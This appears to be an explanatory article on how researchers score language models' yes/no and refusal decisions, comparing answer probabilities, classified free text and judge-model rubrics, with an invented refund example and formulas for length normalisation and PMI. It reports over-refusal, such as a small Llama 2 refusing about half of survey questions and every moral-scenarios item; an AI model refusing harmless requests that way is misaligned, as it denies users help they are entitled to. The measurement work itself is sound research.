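# Scoring yes/no decisions of language models: answer probabilities, generated text and judge models

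## Three ways to read a yes or no from a language model

A language model's refusal rate is the share of test items on which it writes that it will not help, answers "no" to a question about whether to act, or withholds an answer. Researchers report this rate for chat assistants and for models that make decisions inside other software. They have three common ways to decide whether a model refused: compare the probabilities it gives to a fixed list of answers, classify the text of its reply, or have a second model grade the reply against written criteria. These methods can give different results for the same model and question.

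### Tokens, probabilities and prompts

Software cuts a text into tokens before a language model processes it. A token can be a character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark, and in English it averages about three-quarters of a word, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. The words "red", "Red" and "red" with a space in front can be different tokens. The same is true of "yes" and "Yes", so the probability of a yes may be spread over several tokens. The full set of tokens, called the vocabulary, is fixed before training begins, as *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) explains.

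Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes how software uses these probabilities to generate text: it picks a token, adds it to the end of the sequence, and runs the model again. It may always pick the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draw one at random according to the probabilities (sampling), in which case the same input can lead to different replies. A researcher can also calculate the probability of a given string, such as "No, do not approve", without generating any text, by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it.

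The prompt is the text given to the model. One example in the textbook consists of the sentence "John seems happy today.", the question of whether it is grammatically correct, and the word "Answer:". The model then continues the text, and it outputs "Yes" if that is the most probable continuation.

A model that has only learned to predict text may continue such a prompt in any way that resembles its training data. Developers therefore train it further on instructions paired with the desired responses. The resulting instruction-tuned models, which include chat assistants, are better at following requests, but they do not always put the answer first. Wang, Ma and colleagues point out in *My Answer is C* (2024) that an instruction-tuned model may open with "Sure", or refuse if the topic is sensitive. Reasoning models generate internal reasoning tokens before the visible answer, so the first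 token they produce is not the first token of the answer.

### What counts as declining

A refusal-like decision is any answer that counts as declining. The plainest form is an explicit refusal, such as "I can't help with that." *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), a set of prompts for finding unnecessary refusals, uses the term "full refusal" when the model says it cannot answer, meaning that it will not. The term also covers replies that only offer something else, such as advice to decorate a piñata instead of smashing it. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) would call the piñata reply an implicit refusal, because the reader has to infer that the model is declining.

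Answering "no" to a proposed action differs from refusing to answer. Suppose a user asks, "Should I send this email to every customer?" and the model answers "No." The model has fully answered the question and has also declined to endorse the action. Under the XSTest definitions, this would be full compliance, since any direct attempt to answer counts. A researcher who studies decisions would count it as refusal-like, as they would if the model chose a "withhold" option from a printed list.

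Abstention means leaving the question unanswered. Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Know Your Limits*, a survey of the subject, list five ways in which models express it:

- saying that they cannot assist
- disputing the question itself
- giving several perspectives without preferring one
- answering cautiously, with a disclaimer about risk
- declining to give a concrete answer for lack of knowledge or certainty

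A model that answers a yes/no question with a balanced paragraph about both sides may therefore be abstaining, even though nothing in the paragraph sounds like a refusal. Wen and colleagues treat a reply that ignores or reframes the question as a failure to follow instructions, not as an abstention.

The definitions differ most on partial compliance, where the reply delivers some of what the user asked for. If a reply opens by refusing and then does the whole task anyway, Röttger and colleagues label it a partial refusal, while Li and colleagues label it full compliance because they go by what the reply does. Wen and colleagues place abstention on a scale from 0 to 1, with partial abstention in between. This is probably the most faithful description, but a refusal rate needs a yes or no for each item, so somebody has to choose a cut-off.

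Where a researcher cuts off a reply can change its score. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the safety document published with the model, describes a scenario in which the model declined to name a dose for an injection and then gave specific details on making the injection safer. A researcher who counted only the opening sentence would have recorded a refusal, but Anthropic's deliberately conservative grading flagged many replies of this type for their procedural detail.

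### An invented refund request

This example and its numbers are invented. An online shop uses an instruction-tuned model to handle refunds. A customer wants $180 back for headphones and writes that the box arrived empty. The courier's record shows that the parcel weighed as much as a full one. The prompt includes the customer's claim and the courier's record, and ends with "Should the shop approve this refund? Answer yes or no."

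Researchers want to know whether the model approves or declines doubtful refunds. They give it this prompt and score the result in each of the three ways.

### Forced choice: comparing candidate answers

In forced choice, the researcher supplies the prompt and a list of candidate answers, here "Yes" and "No", and the model writes nothing. According to *Concepts & Architecture*, the guide to the testing program lm-evaluation-harness, the model in a multiple-choice task computes a log-probability for each answer choice, given the prompt. The choice with the highest log-probability is the model's answer.

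There are several ways to score an answer by its probability. Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust*, distinguish string scoring from label scoring. String scoring compares the probabilities of the answer texts. In label scoring, the prompt lists the options with labels such as A and B, and the researcher compares the probabilities of the labels. First-token scoring uses only the probabilities for the first token of the reply. Because "Yes" and "No" are usually one token each, string scoring and first-token scoring are nearly equivalent for these answers.

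Suppose that, right after the refund prompt, the model gives a probability of 0.46 to the token "I", 0.22 to "Yes" and 0.13 to "No", with the remaining 0.19 spread over the rest of the vocabulary. The researchers compare only "Yes" and "No", and they record an approval because "Yes" is more probable. If they rescale the two numbers to add up to 1, "Yes" gets 63 percent, which looks like a fairly clear preference even though 65 percent of the original probability was on other tokens.

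Forced choice cannot record an answer that is missing from the list. If the only options are "Yes" and "No", it cannot record an abstention, a request for more evidence or partial compliance. A researcher can add an option such as "Refused", as some opinion surveys do. Wang and colleagues include that option when they compare first-token probabilities, but they note that a model can also decline in its written reply without selecting "Refused". The added option misses those refusals.

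### Free generation: classifying what the model writes

In free generation, the researcher gives the model only a prompt and settings such as the maximum reply length and whether to sample. The model writes until it stops or reaches the limit. The researcher then has to decide what answer the text gives.

With greedy decoding, the reply to the refund prompt starts with "I", the most probable token. Suppose it continues: "I can't provide a yes or no yet, because the courier recorded the weight of a full box. Please ask the customer for a photo of the packaging. Here is an approval message you can send once the photo arrives." A draft of the message follows.

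String matching, a search for fixed words or patterns, classifies the reply with the least computation. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) uses a list of typical refusal phrases, including "I'm unable to" and "I can't" followed by "help", "assist" or "provide", and counts a reply as a refusal if any pattern matches. The refund reply contains "I can't provide", so it counts as a refusal.

A different search would give the opposite result. *Standard Scorers*, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes a scorer in Inspect, the institute's testing software, that checks whether a target appears anywhere in the output. With "yes" as the target, it would match the "yes" in "a yes or no yet" and record an approval. A careful researcher would avoid this silly mistake by asking for the answer in a fixed format and extracting it from there, but the mistake shows how little a string match depends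 on the meaning of the reply.

Alternatively, the researcher can train a classifier, a smaller program or model that learns to categorise replies from examples that people have labelled. Wang and colleagues do this to match free replies to the options of a survey question. A classifier can recognise a refusal in unfamiliar words, but it can only assign the categories that its designers gave it. If those are "yes", "no" and "refusal", the record won't show that the refund reply included a drafted approval message.

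Inspect's pattern-based scorers mark a reply as incorrect when they find no answer in the expected format. A scorer that detects a refusal can give it a separate "no answer" label, but according to UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, the default averaging step converts this label to 0, the same value as a wrong answer. The average alone therefore doesn't show whether a model refused or answered incorrectly.

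A single reply also doesn't show how close the decision was. The refund reply, for example, omits the probabilities of 0.22 for "Yes" and 0.13 for "No". Sampling many replies gives some idea of the spread, but it takes more compute and measures how often whole replies occur rather than comparing two fixed answers.

### Rubric grading by a judge model

A judge model is a language model that labels or grades another model's text. It receives the original request, the reply and instructions, and returns a verdict in a fixed format. In UK AISI's standard version, the judge ends its output with "GRADE: C" for correct or "GRADE: I" for incorrect, and the software extracts the letter with a pattern search.

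The judge's instructions can be very short. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) has the judge return one word, REFUSAL or COMPLY, and tells it to count a polite refusal that redirects the user as REFUSAL. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) uses three labels: direct answer, direct refusal and indirect refusal (suggesting alternatives without answering). It counts both kinds of refusal together. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) has a label for safe partial compliance, where the model engages with a request but withholds the harmful part.

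A judge can also follow a rubric, a written list of criteria, often with weights, that it applies one by one. Suppose the researchers' rubric for the refund request gives two points if the reply states a yes or a no, one point if it mentions the courier's record, and one point if it prepares the shop's next step. Four points mean compliance, zero means refusal, and anything in between means partial compliance. The reply mentions the record and drafts a message but gives no decision, so it earns two points and counts as partial compliance.

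The three methods produced an approval, a refusal and a partial compliance from the same model with the same probabilities. The third verdict depends on the judge's rubric. With the one-word instructions from *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, the judge would probably have returned REFUSAL, matching the phrase list.

A judge can only record what its labels and criteria cover. The refund rubric has no criterion for whether withholding the money was the right decision, so a reply that accused the customer of fraud could earn the same two points. The grade also doesn't show which answer the model would have picked from a list. A judge can also fail to give a usable verdict. UK AISI leaves an item unscored and drops it from the average if the software cannot read the judge's verdict, but normally counts an unreadable answer from the tested model as wrong. If unreadable verdicts are more common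 for some replies, such as long and ambiguous ones, the refusal rate describes only the items that were easier to grade.

### What people use refusal rates for

When scores are used to compare models, the way refusals are counted can change the result, even when everyone agrees on which answers are refusals. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how independent testers scored Claude Fable 5, whose safeguards pass some requests to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. The testing company Vals AI published two sets of scores, one that included the substitute answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. Artificial Analysis published blended scores, which included the substitute answers. Both rules are reasonable, but a blended score is not directly comparable with one that counts refusals as failures.

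Researchers also use refusal rates to detect over-refusal, which is when a model refuses harmless requests. Röttger and colleagues test for it with 250 safe prompts and add 200 unsafe ones for contrast, because a model that complied with every request would get a perfect score if the test had only safe prompts. A low refusal rate is desirable on the safe prompts but not on the unsafe ones, so a scoring method that overcounts refusals makes a model look more cautious than it is on the safe prompts and safer than it is on the unsafe ones.

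Developers base safety claims on such numbers. The main measure in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is the safe completion rate, which measures how often the model's responses and actions stay within the company's safety policies. OpenAI assesses the refusal of legitimate requests separately. Anthropic likewise reports a harmless response rate, the share of replies to harmful requests that did not facilitate the harm, and an over-refusal rate for benign requests. Neither company's main safety measure is strictly a refusal rate, since a reply can be harmless without declining anything. OpenAI also warns that its graders and datasets change over time, so readers should generally not compare new scores with those in older system cards.

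### Two different questions

The three verdicts on the refund need not agree, because the methods do not all measure the same thing. Forced choice measures which answer a model would pick if it had to pick one. Free generation measures what the model does when it can reply freely, whether a phrase list, a classifier or a judge scores the reply. Tsvilodub and colleagues draw a parallel with experiments on people, where researchers sometimes ask participants to choose from a list and sometimes let them give their own answer. Those two tasks need not give the same result either.

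Which question matters depends on how people will use the model. If the shop's software accepts only the more probable of "Yes" and "No", the forced choice takes effect and the customer gets $180. If an employee reads the full reply, the customer gets a request for a photo. A safety claim about a chat assistant concerns the second situation, so a multiple-choice score is at best indirect evidence for it. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) recommends pairing multiple-choice scores in safety assessments with open-ended evaluation, so readers can see whether a score depends on the format.

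## How candidate answers are compared by probability

A forced-choice verdict is computed from the probabilities a model assigns to a few candidate answer strings. Researchers use several formulas, and the choice of formula can change the verdict from yes to no, even with the same model and prompt.

### Scoring a single candidate

Write x for the prompt and a for a candidate answer made up of n tokens, a₁ to aₙ. The product of many token probabilities can be too small for a computer to store accurately, so software adds their logarithms instead. The total is the log-likelihood:

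log P(a | x) = log P(a₁ | x) + log P(a₂ | x, a₁) + … + log P(aₙ | x, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

The logarithm of a probability is never above 0, and a value closer to 0 means a more probable string. The natural logarithm is −0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and −4.61 for a probability of 0.01.

Each additional token lowers a candidate's log-likelihood or leaves it unchanged. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* that this tends to favour short candidates. The usual remedy is length normalisation, which divides the log-likelihood by the number of tokens or characters in the candidate. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a multiple-choice mathematics test, uses length-normalised scores for this reason.

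Length normalisation can reverse a decision. Suppose a user asks an assistant to delete a customer's records, and the researcher's two candidate answers are "Yes" and "No, I will not do that." "Yes" is one token with a log-probability of −1.2. The refusal has eight tokens, counting the comma and the full stop, and a log-likelihood of −4.0, of which the first token, "No", contributes −2.3.

| Scoring rule | "Yes" | "No, I will not do that." | Answer recorded |
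|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | −1.2 | −4.0 | Yes |
| Average per token | −1.2 | −0.5 | No |
| Average per character | −0.40 | −0.17 | No |
| First token only | −1.2 | −2.3 | Yes |

The average is high because most of the refusal is easy to predict once it has started. After "No, I will", each word of "not do that" is likely and raises the average. Adding a ninth token with a log-probability of −0.1 would raise the average from −0.50 to −0.46, even though it would make the whole string slightly less probable.

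The sum tells us how often the model would begin its reply with each answer, which is about 30 percent of the time for "Yes" and about 2 percent for this exact refusal. The average does not correspond to any such frequency. Qian and colleagues note that scores turned back into probabilities are true probabilities only if the scores were not normalised first. In the example, exponentiating the two averages and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives the refusal 67 percent, while the same calculation with the sums gives it 6 percent.

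The sum isn't a fair measure of declining either, because this candidate is only one of hundreds of ways the model could decline. Yes/no decisions are simpler to score with short candidates of equal length, which don't need normalisation.

### First tokens and spellings

First-token scoring is quick because a single run of the model gives the probability of every possible first token. But each probability covers every reply that starts with that token, so the probability of "No" includes both "No, I will not do that." and "No problem, I'll delete them now."

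The same word can also start with different tokens. Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, add up the probabilities of the variants with and without a capital letter and with and without a space in front. For a yes, this gives:

P(yes) = P("Yes") + P("yes") + P(" Yes") + P(" yes")

To combine different spellings of the same answer, the researcher has to add their probabilities before taking the logarithm, since adding the logarithms would multiply the probabilities. Suppose a model gives 0.10 to "Yes", 0.08 to "yes", 0.02 to " Yes", 0.15 to "No" and 0.01 to "no". If the researcher compares only "Yes" and "No", the answer is no, by 0.15 to 0.10, but if all the spellings are included, it is yes, by 0.20 to 0.16.

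Leading spaces are easy to get wrong because many tokenisers attach a space to the word that follows it. With these tokenisers, the natural next token after a prompt ending in "Answer:" is " Yes" with a leading space, so a program that looks up "Yes" without the space reads the probability of an unusual continuation. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) handles such variants through prompt design, using consistent formatting, candidates with leading spaces, and several response formats as a check.

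### The margin and the renormalised share

Researchers often want a number that shows how strongly the model leans one way. One choice is the margin:

margin = log P(Yes) − log P(No)

A positive margin means yes, a negative one means no, and zero is a tie. Another choice is the renormalised share:

share of yes = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

*Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) uses this share as the score of a judge model that must answer with a single token, "Yes" or "No". The share equals 1 / (1 + e^(−margin)), so either measure can be calculated from the other. A margin of 0 gives a share of 50 percent, and a margin of 1.1 gives a share of 75 percent.

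Neither measure depends on the total probability of the two answers. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.90 to "I", which almost always begins "I can't help", 0.06 to "Yes" and 0.02 to "No". The share of yes is 0.06 / 0.08, or 75 percent. A second model that assigns 0.72 to "Yes" and 0.24 to "No" has the same share and the same margin. But when both models write freely, the first refuses about nine times in ten, while the second says yes about seven times in ten.

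The missing quantity is the total probability of the listed answers, which is 0.08 for the first model and 0.96 for the second. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) call this total the probability mass on answer choices in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*. Lovering and colleagues check it before they interpret how a model divides its probability between the options. They consider a total of 0.30 too low for a clear interpretation and examine the division when the total is high, for example above 0.75.

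In their results, the total varied with both the model and its training. In one task the model had to name the colour of a marble drawn from a bag. The base version of Gemma 2 9B, trained only to predict text, gave the listed colours a total probability of 0.39, and the instruction-tuned version gave them 0.99. For Mistral 7B v0.1 the total rose only from 0.30 to 0.54. A model has no reason to refuse a question about marbles, so high totals on this task are weak evidence of high totals on requests that the model might decline.

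### Surface form competition

Researchers worried about low probability mass on the listed answers before refusals became a common subject of study. A model might be marked wrong because it gave more probability to a different wording of the right answer. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, give the example of a question asking what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The only sensible option on the list is "Whirlpool bath", but a model is more likely to write "Bathtub". Probabilities add up to 1, so the probability given to "Bathtub" is unavailable to "Whirlpool bath", which may then score lower than "Puddle". Holtzman and colleagues call this surface form competition, where a surface form is one way of writing an idea.

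Their correction compares the probability of an answer after the question with its probability after a short, generic cue. They call the result domain-conditional pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI score = log P(a | x) − log P(a | cue)

The score measures how much the question raises the probability of an answer, compared with its probability after the cue alone. For a set of common-sense questions, the cue was "? the answer is:". An unusual phrase like "Whirlpool bath" is improbable after this cue, so it can get a high score even if its probability after the question is low.

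In the deletion example, suppose that after the bare cue "Answer:" the model gives "Yes" a log-probability of −1.0 and "No, I will not do that." a log-likelihood of −9.0. The PMI scores are then −0.2 for "Yes" and +5.0 for the refusal, so the researcher records a no. The request makes this refusal about 150 times more probable than the bare cue does, but the model would still write it only 2 percent of the time. PMI can show that a request makes a refusal more likely, but it doesn't estimate how often the model refuses.

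Holtzman and colleagues tested the correction on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models with 16 question sets. It gave the best accuracy, or tied for it, on 62 to 87 percent of the sets, depending on model size. The largest GPT-3 model's accuracy rose from 33.2 to 58.0 percent on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. A different method did best on each of the three exceptions. Length normalisation was most accurate on HellaSwag, where the model chooses the end of a passage, and the plain sum was most accurate on the easier of two sets of school science questions.

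The third exception was BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about passages. With the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3, the corrected score was right 53.5 percent of the time and the plain sum 58.5 percent. A baseline that used only the cue, so it gave the same answer to every question, got 62.2 percent. Holtzman and colleagues conclude that the questions were too hard for these models. The correction may also have helped less here because "yes" and "no" have far fewer synonyms than "whirlpool bath".

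Holtzman and colleagues tested whether competition between wordings was the cause by rearranging a set of cause-and-effect questions. Normally the model scores two different endings for the same beginning. In the rearranged version it scored one fixed ending after two different beginnings, so no two wordings competed. All the scoring rules then gave identical results, as they must when the scored string is always the same. If competition had been lowering the plain sum's accuracy, removing it should have raised that accuracy. Accuracy rose for four of the eight models, stayed level for one and fell for three, including the largest, which went from 85.2 to 83.6 percent. Holtzman and colleagues mention that the rearranged sentences were less natural. That may explain the falls, but it also makes the experiment fairly weak evidence that competition was the cause.

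### More probability on the list, but not always more right answers

Wiegreffe and colleagues tested the idea more directly by asking when competition could change an answer at all. Let P₁ and P₂ be the probabilities of the two most probable listed answers, and M the total for the whole list. Probability outside the list cannot change the result if:

1 − M < P₁ − P₂

In one example, "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, which leaves 0.10 for everything else. Even if all of that 0.10 belonged to synonyms of "puddle", the total for "puddle" and its synonyms would be only 0.45.

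The refund request from the previous section fails this test badly. "Yes" had a probability of 0.22 and "No" had 0.13, a gap of 0.09, while the remaining 0.65 lay outside the list. The model with 75 percent yes also fails, with a gap of 0.04 and a probability of 0.92 outside the list.

The simplest way to raise M, the total probability on the answer options, is to print the options in the prompt and, if necessary, add a solved example. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested this with six models on three sets of multiple-choice questions. When the prompt contained the options and two solved examples, competition could have affected at most 5 percent of the instruction-tuned models' answers. Most of the gain in M came from printing the options. On one broad knowledge test, printing them without the question raised average M from 0 to 67 percent. A high M may therefore simply reflect the model recognising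 the format.

Putting more probability mass on the answer options did not reliably improve accuracy. Accuracy rose with the mass for two instruction-tuned models, FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003. But two base models, GPT-3 curie and OPT 30B, which had only learned to predict text, were most accurate when the mass was lowest. PMI always improved accuracy when the prompt omitted the options, but it generally reduced the accuracy of the strongest models. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore recommend PMI with no options in the prompt for base models, and lettered options without PMI for instruction-tuned models.

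All these models are old now, but wording is still a problem. Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, trained one model on English text and another on a Spanish translation of the same text, so both had seen the same facts. On a set of easy science questions, the plain sum put the English model 5.3 percentage points ahead. Averaging per character widened the gap to 5.9 points and averaging per token to 8.0, while PMI narrowed it to 4.4. None of these formulas removed the gap. When the models wrote their answers instead, they scored 33.1 and 33.2 percent, though a real difference might not show at scores this low.

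Their solution, ParaEval, scores each option under several paraphrases and keeps the highest:

score of an option = the largest log P(paraphrase | x) among its paraphrases

They also compared a model trained on ordinary English with one trained on English that had been translated into Spanish and back. ParaEval reduced the gap between the two models on the science questions from 2.3 points to 0.1. Janeiro and colleagues found that phrasing had similar effects in models with 70 and 120 billion parameters.

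ParaEval takes the maximum probability over wordings because it tests whether a model knows a fact in any form. A refusal rate measures how often the model declines, so the total over all wordings is a better measure. If ten phrasings of a refusal each have a probability of 0.05, the total is 0.5, while the maximum is only 0.05.

To see how much the choice of settings matters to developers, Qian and colleagues scored six small Norwegian models, trained on different text collections, in two ways. One scored full answer texts with unnormalised sums and counted correct answers. The other used lettered options, normalised scores by character count, and measured the probability of the correct answer. The two methods ranked the models in largely opposite orders, with a rank correlation of −0.6, where −1 would be a complete reversal. The settings also differed in how they combined tasks, so the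 reversal cannot be attributed to length normalisation alone.

Qian and colleagues tested models in the middle of training on knowledge questions. Across 26 models with 2 billion parameters each, the raw probability of the correct answer tracked training progress much better than accuracy did. It did better than other measures in 93 percent of comparisons, and in 63 percent for three larger models. PMI did better than other measures at separating real performance from chance in 66 percent of comparisons for the smaller models, but only 17 percent for the larger ones. The results support keeping the raw probabilities, but they don't show which formula best predicts a refusal.

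### Recording refusals

Synonyms of a listed answer are a nuisance in a knowledge test, but a researcher studying refusals may want to measure the probability outside the list. Reporting only each answer's share of the probability within the list discards that information.

Reporting P(Yes), P(No) and the mass outside the list takes no extra work and gives bounds on the result. If replies starting with "Yes" comply and replies starting with "No" decline, the probability of a refusal-like decision is at least P(No) and at most 1 − P(Yes). It equals the lower bound if no replies outside the list are refusals, and the upper bound if all of them are. The range is 0.02 to 0.94 for the model with 0.90 on "I", and 0.13 to 0.78 for the refund request. With ranges this wide, the researcher has to read some replies.

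Alternatively, the list of candidate answers can include refusals. *SDialog* (2025), a paper on a toolkit for building and testing dialogue agents, suggests treating the first token "I" as a sign of refusal, because Llama 3 8B Instruct starts most of its refusals with it. For harmless requests, the first tokens varied more, and the most common, "Here", had an average probability of only 0.26. But "I" can also begin a helpful answer such as "I'd be happy to", so this sign needs to be checked for each model and type of request.

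A longer opening is less ambiguous. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) scores Llama 3.2 3B Instruct by the log-probability of "I can't", adding up the versions with a straight and a curly apostrophe. To check the score, the researchers generated full replies to 11,000 prompts and labelled them with the help of a language model and human reviewers. Llama refused 32 percent of the prompts, and "I can't" accounted for about 88 percent of the refusals. On a balanced sample the score had an AUROC of 0.764, which means that a randomly chosen refused prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen answered one about 76 percent of the time. The score may be good enough for comparing large groups of prompts, but it would misjudge many individual ones.

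*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) goes further and adds up the probabilities of a fixed list of refusal openings:

P(refusal) = the sum of P(y | x) over all strings y on the list

The list includes "I cannot", "I'm not able" and "It is not appropriate". It also includes "No,", which can begin an ordinary answer to a factual question. The sum of the strings' probabilities is a proper probability only if no string on the list is the beginning of another. If a list had both "I cannot" and "I cannot fulfill this request", the sum would double-count every reply that starts with the longer string. Like phrase lists for written replies, such a list also misses any refusal that its compilers didn't think of.

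The total probability of tokens outside the answer list shows only whether the model accepts the format. A low total doesn't prove that the model would have complied, because the prompt itself can suppress a refusal. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, the probability of a refusal token stays near zero throughout the layers of two models when the prompt demands a letter.

### Interfaces that return only some probabilities

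Researchers with a copy of the model can read the probability of every token. Commercial interfaces that return probabilities commonly give only the 20 most probable tokens at each position, which may not include every candidate answer. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026), which compares models' answers with survey results, describes a way to estimate the missing probabilities. The method subtracts the total probability of the 20 tokens from 1, gives each missing option a capped share of the remainder, and rescales the options' probabilities to add up to 1, ignoring all other tokens. If none of the options is among the 20, it gives them all equal probability.

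This is a reasonable approximation for survey research, but it would be misleading in a study of refusals. If a model is so certain to refuse that neither "Yes" nor "No" is among its 20 most probable tokens, the item is recorded as a 50–50 split, so the firmest refusals would look like indecision. It would be better to mark such items as having no usable answer and report how many there were.

### Models that reason before they answer

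In a reasoning model, the first token usually opens the reasoning, so its probability is weak evidence about the decision. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (Kim and No, 2026) found that replies to mathematics problems usually begin with words such as "First", "Let" or "To". In one 7-billion-parameter model, the most probable first token had an average probability of 0.65 and the twentieth most probable about 0.00001. The choice between them had little effect on accuracy. The model solved 87.7 percent of the problems when forced to start with the most probable token and 85.4 percent when forced to start with the twentieth.

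A researcher can instead let the model finish its reasoning and then compare "Yes" and "No". The comparison now depends on the particular reasoning r that the model happened to generate. The probability of a yes for the prompt alone is an average over every possible line of reasoning:

P(Yes | x) = the sum of P(r | x) × P(Yes | x, r) over all r

There are too many possible lines of reasoning to add up, so the researcher has to sample. Suppose seven out of ten samples conclude that the shop should decline the refund, after which "No" has a probability of 0.99, and three conclude that it should approve, after which "No" has a probability of 0.01. The average probability of "No" is about 0.70. Any single sample would have given 0.99 or 0.01, because the reasoning reaches a conclusion before the model answers. For a model like this, averaging the probabilities tells the researcher little more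 than counting the written answers would.

With an open model, the researcher may also be able to skip the reasoning and read the answer straight away, but this measures the model in a mode its users may never see.

### Closed models

Answer probabilities can't be compared for many of the strongest commercial models, because their interfaces don't return them. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove the parameters that request log-probabilities whenever they use a reasoning effort other than "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol have no "none" setting, so forced choice by probability is impossible with them. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have the setting, but using it means testing them without reasoning.

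Turning reasoning off hasn't always been enough to get the log-probabilities needed to compare answers. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user found that with reasoning off, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the log-probability of the most likely token but gave a server error when asked for two or more alternatives. Comparing yes and no requires at least two. Another user later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.4 mini still failed.

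It is less clear whether Google's current models return log-probabilities. A user reports in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash did not return them, although the older Gemini 2.5 Flash did. Another user reports in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)* that a newer Google interface lacks the fields for requesting them. Neither post is official documentation, and the first concerns models older than Gemini 4. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has "always-on adaptive thinking", according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), so reasoning would be a problem for first-token scoring there too.

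Researchers can still estimate probabilities by sampling. If a model refuses a request 90 percent of the time, 100 samples give an estimate with a standard error of 3 percentage points. That is accurate enough for most purposes, but 100 samples will probably miss an answer that the model gives one time in a thousand. Researchers can also ask the model to state a probability, as *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* does with some of its judges. The stated number is generated text and may not match the probabilities the model uses to produce its tokens.

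Some studies use different scoring methods for different models. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* scores open models by log-likelihood and closed models by the text they generate, because the closed models' probabilities are inaccessible. There may be no better option, but a gap between an open and a closed model could then come partly from the scoring. This risk is greater for refusal rates, because a closed model can refuse in its text, while an open model scored only on "Yes" and "No" cannot.

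## The same questions answered by picking an option and in free text

Several research groups have put the same questions to the same models and recorded the answers in more than one way. Some kept the prompt fixed and read the answer from both the probabilities and the written reply, so any difference between the two comes from the scoring. Others removed the answer options from the prompt, so a difference can also arise because the model has a different task.

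### First-token and written answers to one prompt

In *My Answer is C*, an early comparison from 2024, Wang and colleagues put 414 questions about public issues from Pew Research Center surveys to six instruction-tuned models: three sizes of Llama 2 Chat, two versions of Mistral 7B Instruct, and Mixtral 8x7B Instruct. They asked each question ten times, with the options in a different order each time. For each prompt, they recorded the option letter with the highest first-token probability. They then let the model write its reply and used a trained classifier to match the text to an option or to a refusal. The classifier was right on 99 percent of hand-labelled replies, compared with 55 percent for string matching, so misread replies probably explain little of the results that follow.

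The instructions came in four versions. The loosest told the model to select one of the listed options. One stricter version told it to give only a single letter, and another told it to start its answer with a single letter. The fourth showed the desired format with a dummy question that ended in "Answer: C".

The first token and the written answer disagreed on up to 66.2 percent of items for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The rate fell with size, to 13.3 percent for the 70-billion-parameter version, and the Mistral models generally had lower rates than the Llama models. The strictest plain instruction led to less disagreement than the loosest instruction for every model except the newer Mistral 7B.

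Refusals accounted for a large part of the disagreement. The smallest Llama 2 refused up to 51.4 percent of the questions in its written replies, while the largest refused fewer than 10 percent. But in a considerable part of the disagreement, the model did answer, and its written reply chose a different opinion from the one indicated by its most probable letter.

The same small model also refused every question in the "moral scenarios" part of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. A researcher who compared only first tokens, without reading the replies, would miss these refusals and report an ordinary mixture of right and wrong answers.

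In five of the six models, the version with the dummy question produced more disagreement between first tokens and written answers than the strictest plain instruction. With the largest Llama 2, first-token scoring picked C about 85 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent under the strictest plain instruction, while the written answers were much more evenly spread. The example answer was C, and it had shifted the first-token probabilities towards that letter. When Wang and colleagues replaced "C" with "A/B/C", both the first tokens and the written answers moved towards A and B. An example answer is therefore risky in any test of yes/no decisions, where there may be no correct answer to show.

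Wang and colleagues also used entropy to measure how much a model's answer changed when they shuffled the options. Entropy is 0 if the model chooses the same option every time and rises as its choices spread out. Under the loosest instruction, the small Llama 2 had an entropy of 1.19 when its answer was read from the first token and 0.41 when it was read from the text. Text answers were more consistent for five of the six models, all except Mixtral. Refusals inflate the Llama models' consistency, because a model that refuses a question in all ten orders gets a perfect score, and the small Llama 2 refused about half the questions.

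A second study deals with this objection, at least in part, by using exam questions, which models refuse less often. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, gave MMLU questions to four models and disturbed them with typing errors, swapped letters, swapped words and reordered options. They told the models to answer with a single letter. The first token and the text still disagreed on 56.8 percent of items for Gemma 7B and on 10.2 percent for Mistral 7B. Reordering the options had the largest effect:

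| Model | Entropy by first token | Entropy by text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.52 | 0.52 |

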